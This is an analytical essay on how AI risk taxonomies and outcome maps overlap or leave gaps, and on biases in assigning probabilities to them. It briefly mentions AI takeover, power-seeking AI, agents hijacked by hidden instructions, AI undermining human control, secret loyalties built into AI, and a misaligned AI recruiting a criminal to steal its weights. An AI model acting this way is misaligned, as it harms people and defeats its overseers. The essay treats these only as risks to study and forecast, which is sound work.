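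On Bengio and colleagues' list, the break-in is a malfunction because AI systems behaved in an unexpected and harmful way. But the section on cyberattacks is under malicious use, so someone sorting by subject will put the break-in there. The two categories overlap elsewhere in the report too. Malfunctions include deliberate acts, such as hijacking an AI agent with hidden instructions or directing an AI system to undermine human control. The section on manipulation is under malicious use but also covers users who become dependent on AI without anyone intending it.

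Even the plainest case of misuse, a chatbot helping hackers, can also fit the definition of misalignment. If the chatbot "knows" that its developer would object, it has knowingly caused harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly enough to include information that is somewhere in the system or its training but that the system can't put into words. Their shorter summary is easier to apply because it separates misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI.

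The one outright gap is the company head who seizes power. Misuse and misalignment both require harm that the developer did not intend, a mistake requires an AI system that doesn't know it is causing harm, and structural risks exclude harms that somebody intends. If "developer" means the company, a leader who acts without the board's knowledge would count as a misuser, but a takeover by the company's whole leadership would still fit none of the four categories. Shah and colleagues mention that AI may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, but their definitions don't cover such a takeover.

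Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They treat accidents and races between developers as "risk amplifiers" that make all three worse, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give each its own category. Grey and Segerie chose their categories to aid explanation and expect most real risks to combine several of them. Two forecasters using different lists could agree about every event and still report very different totals for "misuse".

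*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviewed many lists of AI risks and found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk by seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether one agent or several caused it. Six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, which makes 192 configurations. This grid can give a mixed case its own cell, but the values still need testing. For example, Chin codes attacks with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. A second person would probably disagree, because a virus could kill millions of people who had no part in the attack.

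### The MIT repository

The largest study of lists of AI risks is a database at MIT. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) introduced it with 777 risks from 43 existing taxonomies. By March 2026 it had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies, as Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in a later version of the paper. These totals count entries, so the same danger can be counted once for each taxonomy that mentions it. The average number of entries per taxonomy also rose, from about 18 to 23.

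The team classifies the entries in two ways. Its causal scheme is a grid with three dimensions: what caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after the AI system was deployed.

| Dimension | Shares of classified entries | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI 42%, human 38% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | About 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

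Each entry gets exactly one value per dimension, so the 27 cells don't overlap. But this leaves a large "other" value that mixes two different groups. Under cause, it includes risks that arise from people and AI systems acting on each other, which is a third kind of cause, and risks whose descriptions were too vague to specify a cause. The Hugging Face break-in might belong in the first group. Separating the groups would show how often a risk doesn't fit the choice between human and AI.

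Another 14% of entries are unclassified in the causal scheme, mostly because their sources gave too little information or listed something that wasn't a risk, such as "Governance – Regulation".

The second scheme sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not mutually exclusive. The subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and AI that fails, so it overlaps with the subdomains for weapons and for AI that pursues its own goals. People sorting risks should record subdomain names instead of numbers, because the same number can refer to different subdomains. Subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*.

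The repository is most useful for finding gaps. The average taxonomy covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Taxonomies most often omit the welfare and rights of AI systems, which appear in 3% of them, and multi-agent risks, which appear in 7%. The MIT team had no subdomain for multi-agent risks in 2024 and added one later. A list without that category looks out of date now that hundreds of agents have taken part in a single attack.

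These percentages measure how often authors mention a risk, not how likely it is. The repository is built from existing lists, so it can't reveal a danger that nobody has listed. Its schemes also haven't passed the test with two sorters, because Slattery and colleagues haven't checked whether people outside their team would classify the same risks in the same way. They recommend that someone do so.

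### Pathways that early lists missed

In the late 2010s, people commonly divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person uses the technology badly or a system misbehaves. A technology can also change the situation in which sensible people make decisions. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, for example, each side would have more reason to strike early in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed and nobody wanted a war. They called this structural risk. DeepMind's fourth area comes from this line of work.

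An AI catastrophe can build up through smaller disruptions instead of happening as one big event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative scenario, scams and fake videos could erode trust while cyberattacks weaken infrastructure and job losses strain politics. Society could survive any one of these, but together they could leave it so fragile that an ordinary shock brings it down.

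A list of causes has a category for each part of this story but not for the whole, so anyone sorting it would have to put it in nearly every category. Someone who estimates the risk of each cause separately may find each one small and miss the collapse. The argument depends on harms accumulating, which they won't do if societies recover between shocks.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore human interests for long. If AI systems did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests, and people would have less and less power to correct this. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any person intending harm.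 For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on automated companies would have less reason to listen to its voters, who would then find it harder to regulate those companies.

The most disputed step is the claim that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't disempower anyone who keeps the right to decide and a realistic way to replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a firm or country that uses that right to go back to slower human decisions falls behind its competitors. Bengio and colleagues call such scenarios "passive" loss of control and discuss them only in part.

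The last of these pathways is a seizure of power by a small group of people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, started from the fact that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do their work would remove that safeguard. The three authors describe three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
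- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then deploy widely, including in the armed forces.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

This danger is easy to overlook on a list that divides risks into misuse and misalignment, because the AI system does what its makers want and the misuser is an insider. Hendrycks and colleagues had already given the concentration of power its own section in 2023, under malicious use, and warned that censorship and mass surveillance could make it irreversible. The 2026 safety report doesn't give the danger its own section, even though Davidson and Hadshar both belonged to the report's writing group. A gap in a list can therefore reflect a decision about scope rather than an oversight, and the reader can't tell which from the list alone.

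Newer work has begun to list these pathways separately. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) has one entry for people who use an aligned AI system to dominate the world and another for accumulative risk. It also points out that preventing a misuse catastrophe for some years doesn't end the danger, because the technology, the institutions and the people in charge all change.

In all four cases the authors found the gap by questioning something that every item on the existing lists shared: a culprit, a single event, an AI system that disobeys or a misuser from outside. Sorting more incidents would probably not have revealed it. After sorting the cases, the test should therefore also involve writing down what all the categories assume, inventing a case in which that assumption is false, and checking whether the case fits anywhere.

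### When overlap does no harm

Shah and colleagues give a good reason to accept overlap in their list. The list is for choosing countermeasures, and they expect that using the countermeasures from both areas will be enough in most cases that fall under two. For example, if a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to steal its weights, monitoring the AI and keeping criminals out are both worth doing, whichever area the case belongs to.

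The reply is right about lists that assign work. Suppose a company faces 100 possible incidents. Its misuse team prepares for 60 and its misalignment team for 50, with 20 in common. Together they cover 60 + 50 − 20 = 90. The overlap duplicates some effort but may even help, since one team can catch what the other misses. The ten incidents that neither team covers are a bigger problem. For someone adding probabilities, overlap is as serious as a gap, because 60% and 50% add up to 110%.

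A list that assigns work can group research by what researchers do instead of by the harm it addresses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does this, with a first part on assessing risks and a second on developing trustworthy systems. A researcher who builds better tests doesn't have to choose between misuse and misalignment, because the tests can help with both.

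Overlap causes trouble when work on one risk makes another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI system that reliably does what people want will also do what malicious people want. They think this conflict can be avoided in principle, and recommend methods that reduce both risks, including controls on what AI systems can do and, above all, good governance. If they are right, a team making steady progress on misalignment may be adding to the misuse team's problems, so someone has to monitor both risks.

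A risk can also have a category without anyone working on it. DeepMind's list includes gradual disempowerment under structural risks, but Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because addressing them mostly requires new norms and institutions, which one developer can't supply. A government that adopts the list should therefore name a body responsible for each area. Cases that mix areas also need a responsible body, or the misuse and misalignment teams may each assume the other is dealing with them.

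## Checking maps of AI outcomes for overlaps and gaps

A list of risks leaves out futures in which AI benefits people or makes little difference, so anyone who wants probabilities for every way the transition could end needs a map of outcomes. The best-known maps were mostly meant to widen readers' imagination, but forecasters have put probabilities on some of them. A shorter form of the test for lists of risks works here too, which is to look for one future that fits two categories and another that fits none.

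### Catastrophes and aftermaths

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He sorted these catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it has nearly the greatest productive power and control over nature possible.

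- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Three yes-or-no questions produce these classes. Did humanity reach maturity? If not, did it die out? If it did reach maturity, were its prospects good at the time? The last question can be hard to answer because Bostrom's flawed realization includes civilizations that begin splendidly but are bound to decay. A splendid civilization that collapses after three centuries belongs there if the collapse was inevitable and under subsequent ruination if it was bad luck, and there may be no way to tell which. A war that kills half of humanity, after which the other half recovers,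 fits none of the classes because Bostrom classifies only existential catastrophes. A fifth class for "no existential catastrophe" would complete the map.

The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve scenarios, covering good futures as well as bad ones. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two. In "Libertarian Utopia", people and superintelligent machines live in peace because of property rights. In "Conquerors", AI gets rid of us. Between these extremes are a "Zookeeper" AI that keeps some unhappy humans, an "Enslaved God" whose owners can use it for good or ill, and "Reversion", in which people return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish.

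Some of the twelve scenarios are about who rules, some about how people share wealth, and others about what prevents superintelligence, so they aren't all answers to one question. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from creating another one. In "Egalitarian Utopia", people abolish property and live on a guaranteed income. People could abolish property while a gatekeeper is in place, and that future would fit both scenarios.

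None of the twelve scenarios covers a future in which superintelligence proves too hard to build and life goes on much as it does now, with useful AI tools. In Conn's summary, the worlds that never get superintelligence lack it because of a surveillance state, a return to the pre-technological past or human extinction.

### Five worlds on a tree

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak map AI outcomes as a decision tree. The tree first separates futures in which AI fizzles out from the rest. It then divides the rest by whether civilization recognizably continues, and splits each of those branches into a good world and a bad one.

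- AI-Fizzle: AI runs out of steam and disappoints people, much as nuclear power did.
- Futurama: civilization continues, and AI is a tool that does far more good than harm.
- AI-Dystopia: civilization continues, but AI brings surveillance, mass job losses and a tiny, rich elite.
- Singularia: civilization changes beyond recognition, and superintelligent AI treats people as a benevolent god would.
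- Paperclipalypse: superintelligent AI wipes people out, through hostility or indifference.

Aaronson and Barak modeled their worlds on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds that mathematicians might turn out to live in. They point out that their worlds, unlike his, don't correspond to mutually exclusive conjectures. They also say that their list isn't meant to be exhaustive, and that humanity could end up in a mixture of these worlds or move from one to another.

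The tree's weak point is its last question, "good or bad?", which often has no definite answer. Aaronson and Barak admit that some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia. When John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs belonged, Aaronson replied that it depended on whether one considers life as a cyborg "heaven, hell, or neither".

The descriptions are also narrower than the branches. The branch for bad outcomes in which civilization does not recognizably continue should include a world where AI keeps a few million people in reserves, but in the description of Paperclipalypse everyone is dead. Someone sorting futures by the descriptions would therefore have nowhere to put this one, even though it fits on the tree.

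Forecasters have used the five worlds as answers to a Metaculus question (*Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?*, 2024) and to two markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money (*Which AI future will we get?* and *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*). The table gives one snapshot of each.

| World | Metaculus, resolves in 2050 | Manifold, closest world wins | Manifold, moderators decide in 2150 |
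|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 6% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 30% | 7% |

Each column adds up to about 100%, which leaves no room for "none of these", so forecasters have to fit every other future into the listed worlds. One market resolves to whichever world is closest. That rule makes the map complete even if the definitions leave gaps, but it also means that the 36% for Futurama includes every future that a judge might round to it. The market's creator may also split an edge case between several answers. In the other market, a trader asked whether AI-Fizzle would include a world that stops pursuing superintelligence because of a third world war.

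The two Manifold columns are more similar than they look. In both, the worlds where civilization recognizably continues get 45%, and Singularia and Paperclipalypse together get nearly half (49% and 45%). The columns differ on whether the superintelligence will be kind. The tree shows where this disagreement is, which a list of twelve stories could not. The prices are unreliable, though, because few traders will bother to correct the odds on a bet that pays out in 2150, and a winning bet on Paperclipalypse is worth nothing.

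The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts can also differ without contradicting each other, because they are for different dates. A world could be Futurama in 2050 and Singularia by 2150.

### Strategies and opinions

Some maps that seem to sort outcomes sort something else. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes four scenarios by how governments respond to advanced AI.

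- Off Switch and Halt: countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and probably use them.
- US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI development everywhere.
- Light-Touch: governments mostly leave the companies alone, which MIRI's *Summary* likens to the situation in April 2026.
- Threat of Sabotage: great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far.

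Barnett and Scher call these scenarios illustrative and expect reality to be some mix of them. Sabotage only works as a deterrent if rivals can monitor each other's projects and stop them in time. Barnett and Scher think this may take so much coordination that the arrangement would resemble an off switch. A world with both mutual inspections and standing threats would fit two of the scenarios. None of them covers a Chinese national project that wins the race.

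The scenarios also don't specify a final outcome. In their diagram of how one scenario can lead to another, Barnett and Scher assume that the world avoids catastrophe at every step. A separate table rates each scenario's risk of loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in (a harmful regime or set of values that nobody can dislodge). The US National Project rates high on all of these except misuse, while the halt rates low on all except lock-in, where it is in the middle.

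Keeping responses and dangers apart is a sound design because a reader who thinks AI will be easy to control can change the ratings and keep the scenarios. To be a partition, the table would need a row for other responses, a column for futures with none of the four harms, and a rule for futures with more than one.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first group expects the first actor with superintelligence to be able to overpower everyone else (the "dominance doctrine"). The second expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence (the "extinction doctrine"). The third expects AI to do much of people's work without upending the economy or the system of states (the "replacement doctrine").

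As a map of futures, these three groups would overlap and leave a gap. If the United States used superintelligence to disarm its rivals and then lost control of it ten years later, people who expected dominance and people who expected extinction would both have been right. If a superintelligence took orders from nobody and treated everyone well, all three groups would have been wrong. But the groups are meant to sort opinions, and the difficulty there is that some experts don't fit neatly into one group. An expert can give 40% to dominance and 40% to extinction, and Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way. The number of experts in each group would be weak evidence of how likely each future is.

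The names can also mislead. Amadori and colleagues count futures where people survive in permanent subjugation as part of the extinction doctrine. They also reproduce Wikipedia's list of experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from loss of control, which puts Paul Christiano, who helped create a training method behind ChatGPT, at 50%.

### Three probabilities of a bad future

Christiano published a more detailed set of guesses in 2023, and none of them is a 50% chance of extinction. Three of the figures are easy to confuse:

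| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most" to mean more than half. A takeover is a world that AI systems govern after people failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping people. Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator", an AI that most people are glad to have in charge, would therefore probably not count as a takeover.

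The three figures add up to 88%, but they are not chances of three separate things. For any two events A and B, the probabilities alone set limits on the overlap:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The probability that both events happen can't exceed the probability of the less likely one. It can be zero unless the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, and then it must be at least the excess. Christiano also explained how his figures break down, so we can compare these limits with the overlaps he had in mind.

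| Pair of events | Lowest possible overlap | Highest possible overlap | Christiano's breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover; most humans die | 0% | 20% | 11% |
| Takeover; irreversibly bad future | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| Most humans die; irreversibly bad future | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Given only the three headline figures, the chance of at least one of these events could be anywhere from 46%, if the most likely event includes the other two, to 88%, if none of them overlap.

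The breakdown settles the matter. Of the 20% chance that most humans die, 11 points come from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% is the sum of all takeovers (22%), those other mass deaths (9%) and everything else that could permanently spoil the future (15%), such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. The chance of at least one of the three events is therefore 46%, and his guesses can be rewritten as a partition:

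| Cell | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Takeover, but most humans don't die within those ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die within those ten years | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly bad | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The second row would include a takeover in which most people died in the twelfth year, so the first two rows don't show that half of all takeovers spare most people. The third row depends on a simplification that Christiano acknowledged. He treated the chance that most people die without a takeover as about the same as the chance of extinction, but a war that killed 60% of humanity might leave survivors who recover. He also warned that his numbers change from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

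The 11% guess best matches the description in Wikipedia's list, though it includes disasters with survivors. The 46% is closer to 50%, but it covers futures in which nobody dies and some in which AI is only indirectly responsible. The 50% may come from another occasion. Anyone comparing the 50% with another expert's figure should first find out which event each expert meant.

### When only one answer can win

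Overlap causes a different problem in a betting market. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, started the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which people bet on what the reason will be. The answers are pathways to success, and several can be true at once.

Suppose early AI makes governments wiser, governments then delay more powerful systems, and researchers use the time to have AI do most of the work of aligning its successors. This future fits at least three of the market's answers: AI improves "sanity and coordination" (5%), a tremendous effort delays AI for long enough to solve alignment (5%), and making AI "do our AI alignment homework" just works (13%). A note on the coordination answer says that it does not exclude the others, but the market's description has no general rule for choosing between several true answers. A 2025 clarification covers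 only one case. The answer about an AI whose strange goals happen to produce a happy universe won't win if careful alignment work was the real reason.

For example, suppose that AI successfully does the alignment research in 30% of okay futures and a long delay is essential in 20%, including 10% where both are true. If traders expect the judge to choose the research answer when both are true, the fair prices are 30% for research and 10% for delay. If they expect the judge to choose delay, the fair prices are 20% for each. The prices differ even though the traders' beliefs about AI are the same in both cases.

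An answer can't win more often than it is true, so even if traders are well informed, the 13% for AI doing the alignment homework is only a lower limit on how often that plan would work in okay futures. A planner who treated the 13% as the plan's chance of success would probably undervalue the research.

Publishing a first-match rule would solve this, and so would using a separate yes-or-no question for each answer. Manifold also lists two related questions. In one, several tags can together make up the reason. The other, on whether Yudkowsky's market will end without any valid answer, stands at 29%.

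The market has a residual cell, "Something wonderful happens that isn't well-described by any option listed", priced at 8%. Its meaning changes whenever someone adds an option, so two prices from different months may refer to different sets of futures.

### Four futures that maps tend to miss

Four kinds of future cause trouble again and again. The table checks them against the four maps of outcomes and strategies.

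| Future | Bostrom | Tegmark | Aaronson and Barak | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People survive in comfort, but most of the possible value is lost | Flawed realization or permanent stagnation | Only some forms, such as "Gatekeeper" | Probably Futurama or Singularia, as a good world | A kind of lock-in, but not a scenario |
| Countries agree on a lasting halt | Permanent stagnation if it never ends; otherwise none | None | AI-Fizzle, loosely | Off Switch and Halt |
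| AI turns out well in some countries and badly in others | None | None | None | None |
| A terrible state of affairs later reverses | None | None | Depends on the date | None |

**Survival with most value lost.** In Yudkowsky's market, an outcome counts as okay only if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future and existing people suffer no death or other awful fate. If everyone lived in luxury in the solar system but AI turned the rest of the galaxy into something worthless, the outcome would not count as okay, though most people would say things had gone well.

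In his 2025 essays *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such losses could matter more than extinction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that humanity has a 90% chance of survival and that the futures in which it survives are worth on average 20% of the best one. The expected value is then 18% of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 20%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90%. The conclusion depends on whether a world of a few billion happy people is already nearly as good as a world can be. If it is, most comfortable futures are close to the maximum and little value is lost. A map-maker doesn't need to settle this, but should split "people survive and are in control" into at least two cells so that readers can see the disagreement.

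**A lasting halt.** Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI could "fizzle by political fiat" but don't pursue the question. A halt and a fizzle may look alike in 2050, since neither world has superintelligence, but they need different plans because somebody can break a halt. MIRI therefore wants any long-term moratorium to be global and enforceable, with close monitoring of advanced chips. Tegmark's futures without superintelligence include no voluntary agreement between free countries, so a reader could easily conclude that only tyranny or a return to the past can stop AI. Two of Christiano's three time periods start when someone builds powerful AI, so a world that never builds it falls into the remaining 54%, alongside utopia.

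**Different outcomes in different countries.** Most maps give all of humanity or civilization a single outcome. Suppose that by 2050 one country has used AI to end poverty, its neighbour has used the same systems to watch every citizen, and a third has lost its export industries and received nothing in return. Calling this a mixture of Futurama and AI-Dystopia puts it in two categories. The map-maker could put it in one by using a threshold based on population, such as "more than half of the world's people live under governments that they can vote out". The map-maker could also ask the question separately about the countries that matter most to the plan, but this would make the grid larger.

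**States that later reverse.** Bostrom's classes, Tegmark's scenarios and Christiano's estimates all rely on words such as "permanent", "forever" or "irreversibly". If AI systems took over in 2045 and people regained control in 2070, Christiano's estimates would have no cell for that outcome, because he added the whole 22% for takeovers to his total for irreversibly bad futures.

Nobody can observe on a given date that a state of affairs will last forever. If the map describes a fixed date, this future counts as a takeover on a map of 2050 but not on a map of 2100. If durability matters, the map-maker can ask questions that people could answer at the time, such as whether AI systems have governed for at least twenty years and whether any group of humans still has the means to remove them.

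## Putting probabilities on the cells

Once every cell has a definition that people could check on the chosen date, a forecaster can give each cell a probability. The probabilities in a partition must add up to 100%, and splitting a cell must leave its total unchanged. If a forecaster gives "people lose control to AI" 12%, and the map-maker later splits that cell into a sudden loss and a gradual one, the two new cells' probabilities must add up to 12%.

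People's judgements often break these rules. The same person with the same knowledge will give an event a higher or lower probability depending on how the possibilities are divided, so the map-maker influences the forecast.

### Branches that nobody misses

In a classic study, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would explain. One group saw seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Two other groups saw the diagram with three branches missing. If these students had noticed the omissions, they would have counted the missing branches' failures under "all other problems".

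| Diagram | What "all other problems" should have got | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | | 8 |
| Without the starting system, ignition and vandalism | 47 | 14 |
| Without the battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 61 | 23 |

The middle column shows the total that the first group gave to the missing branches and "all other problems". Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still raised "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave it more weight in total.

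*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern in its first experiment, where people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little. So if a map-maker leaves gradual disempowerment off a list, much of its probability will likely go to the named cells instead of "none of the above".

### Why a divided event seems likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

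P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually think of more evidence for an event when its description lists its parts. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death had natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, the three estimates added up to 73%.

According to the theory, people's probability judgements of two exhaustive alternatives add up to 100%, but their separate judgements of three or more tend to total more than 100%. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that listing parts also raised people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel.

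### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's answers drift towards an equal share for every cell, even when they give all the probabilities at once and must make them add up to 100%. Fox and Clemen suggest that a typical forecaster starts from equal shares and then adjusts too little for what they know. Across five studies, knowledge of the subject reduced the drift, but even leading decision analysts showed it.

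The wording of a question alone can set the number of cells. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities and a starting probability of 1/2, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven and a starting probability of 1/7. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated experiments of this type with 603 Americans and, according to a recommendation from Peer Community In, found the effect in most scenarios, though it was weaker than in the original research.

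A simple formula describes the drift. If a map has n cells and w is the weight that the forecaster's real belief gets:

Stated probability = w × belief + (1 − w) × 1/n

Suppose a forecaster really believes there is a 10% chance that people lose control to AI, and w is 0.7. Asked a plain yes-or-no question, the forecaster will answer 7% + 15% = 22%. On a map with five cells, the answer falls to 7% + 6% = 13%. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same drift in people's lower and upper limits, so giving a range instead of a single number doesn't prevent it.

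### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock is best known for asking experts to predict political events and then following the results for almost 20 years, as Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* also reports a test of scenario planning. Experts considered possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan. Some worked through detailed scenarios for each possibility before judging how likely it was.

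The scenarios made more futures seem likely, and the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They could imagine how almost anything might happen, and gave too much probability to too many outcomes. The hedgehogs, experts committed to one big idea, changed their minds less.

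The exercises may have widened the experts' imagination, which is what most scenario planners want, but their probability estimates got worse. Anyone who writes a vivid story for each cell would be safer collecting the probabilities before handing out the stories.

### Multiplying along a branch

On a map built as a tree, a forecaster can estimate the answer to each question instead of judging the cells directly. The probability of a cell is then the product of the answers that lead to it, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier answers were right:

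P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The best-known use of this method in AI is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote while at the funder Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. The last column of the table, calculated from his estimates, gives the chance that each premise is the first to fail.

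| Premise | Estimate, given the earlier premises | Chance that the chain stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 31.2% |
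| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |
| All six hold | | 5.1% |

The seven figures in the last column add up to 100%, because the chain is a partition with seven cells. The 94.9% outside the final cell includes nuclear wars, AI-enabled dictatorships and every other disaster that can happen without all six premises being true, so it is not the chance of a good future.

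Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to several estimates can produce a change that large. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates and raising the sixth to 100% gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Reviewers of the report who used their own estimates reached totals from far below one in 100,000 to more than 75%.

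### Do long chains make disaster look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an article from August 2015 in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

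Yudkowsky gives three reasons why multiplying probabilities across stages can produce too low an estimate. First, people don't fully take in what it would mean for the earlier stages to have happened. If Trump had survived the first four, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver expected in 2015, and his chance at the fifth would have been well above 50%. Second, people are reluctant to assign 95% or 99% to any stage, even when it is that likely, and the product of several moderate probabilities is soon close to zero. Third, an outcome may not need every stage on the list. For example, AI systems might take power without first causing $1 trillion of damage.

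The experiments that found a drift towards equal shares support this objection. Someone with no idea about any of Carlsmith's six premises might give each a 50% chance, which puts 50% on the first exit and 1/64, or 1.6%, on the catastrophe. If the same seven cells were presented as a flat list, that person would give the catastrophe 1/7, or 14%.

If an outcome needs six things to happen, multiplying their conditional probabilities is correct, and the mistakes Yudkowsky describes are in the estimates. Carlsmith acknowledged that his method might be biased in this way. Judging the whole story at once has its own bias. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than other forecasters gave to the break alone. The extra detail made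 the story more convincing, although it could only make it less probable. That mistake would have been harder to make if the forecasters had judged the invasion first and the break second.

Other critics think the whole chain points the wrong way. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that survival needs many things to go right and that disaster needs only one of them to go wrong. If there are n independent routes to disaster, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is:

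1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%. But the routes are rarely independent, since good institutions would block several of them at once, and a long list exaggerates the danger if it counts the same disaster twice under different names. The argument also takes the form Yudkowsky warned about, multiplying many probabilities to get a small one, in this case the probability of survival. *AI Survival Stories* counts four ways to survive, and disaster happens only if all four fail, so its structure tends to make disaster look less likely.

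A forecaster can test for this bias by writing one chain of steps that lead to disaster and another of steps needed for survival. Suppose each chain has five steps, and the forecaster gives every step 60%. Each chain then has a probability of about 8%, for a total of about 16%. If disaster and survival are the only two outcomes, the total should be 100%, so at least one chain contains unnecessary steps or probabilities that are too low.

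### How much to leave for "none of the above"

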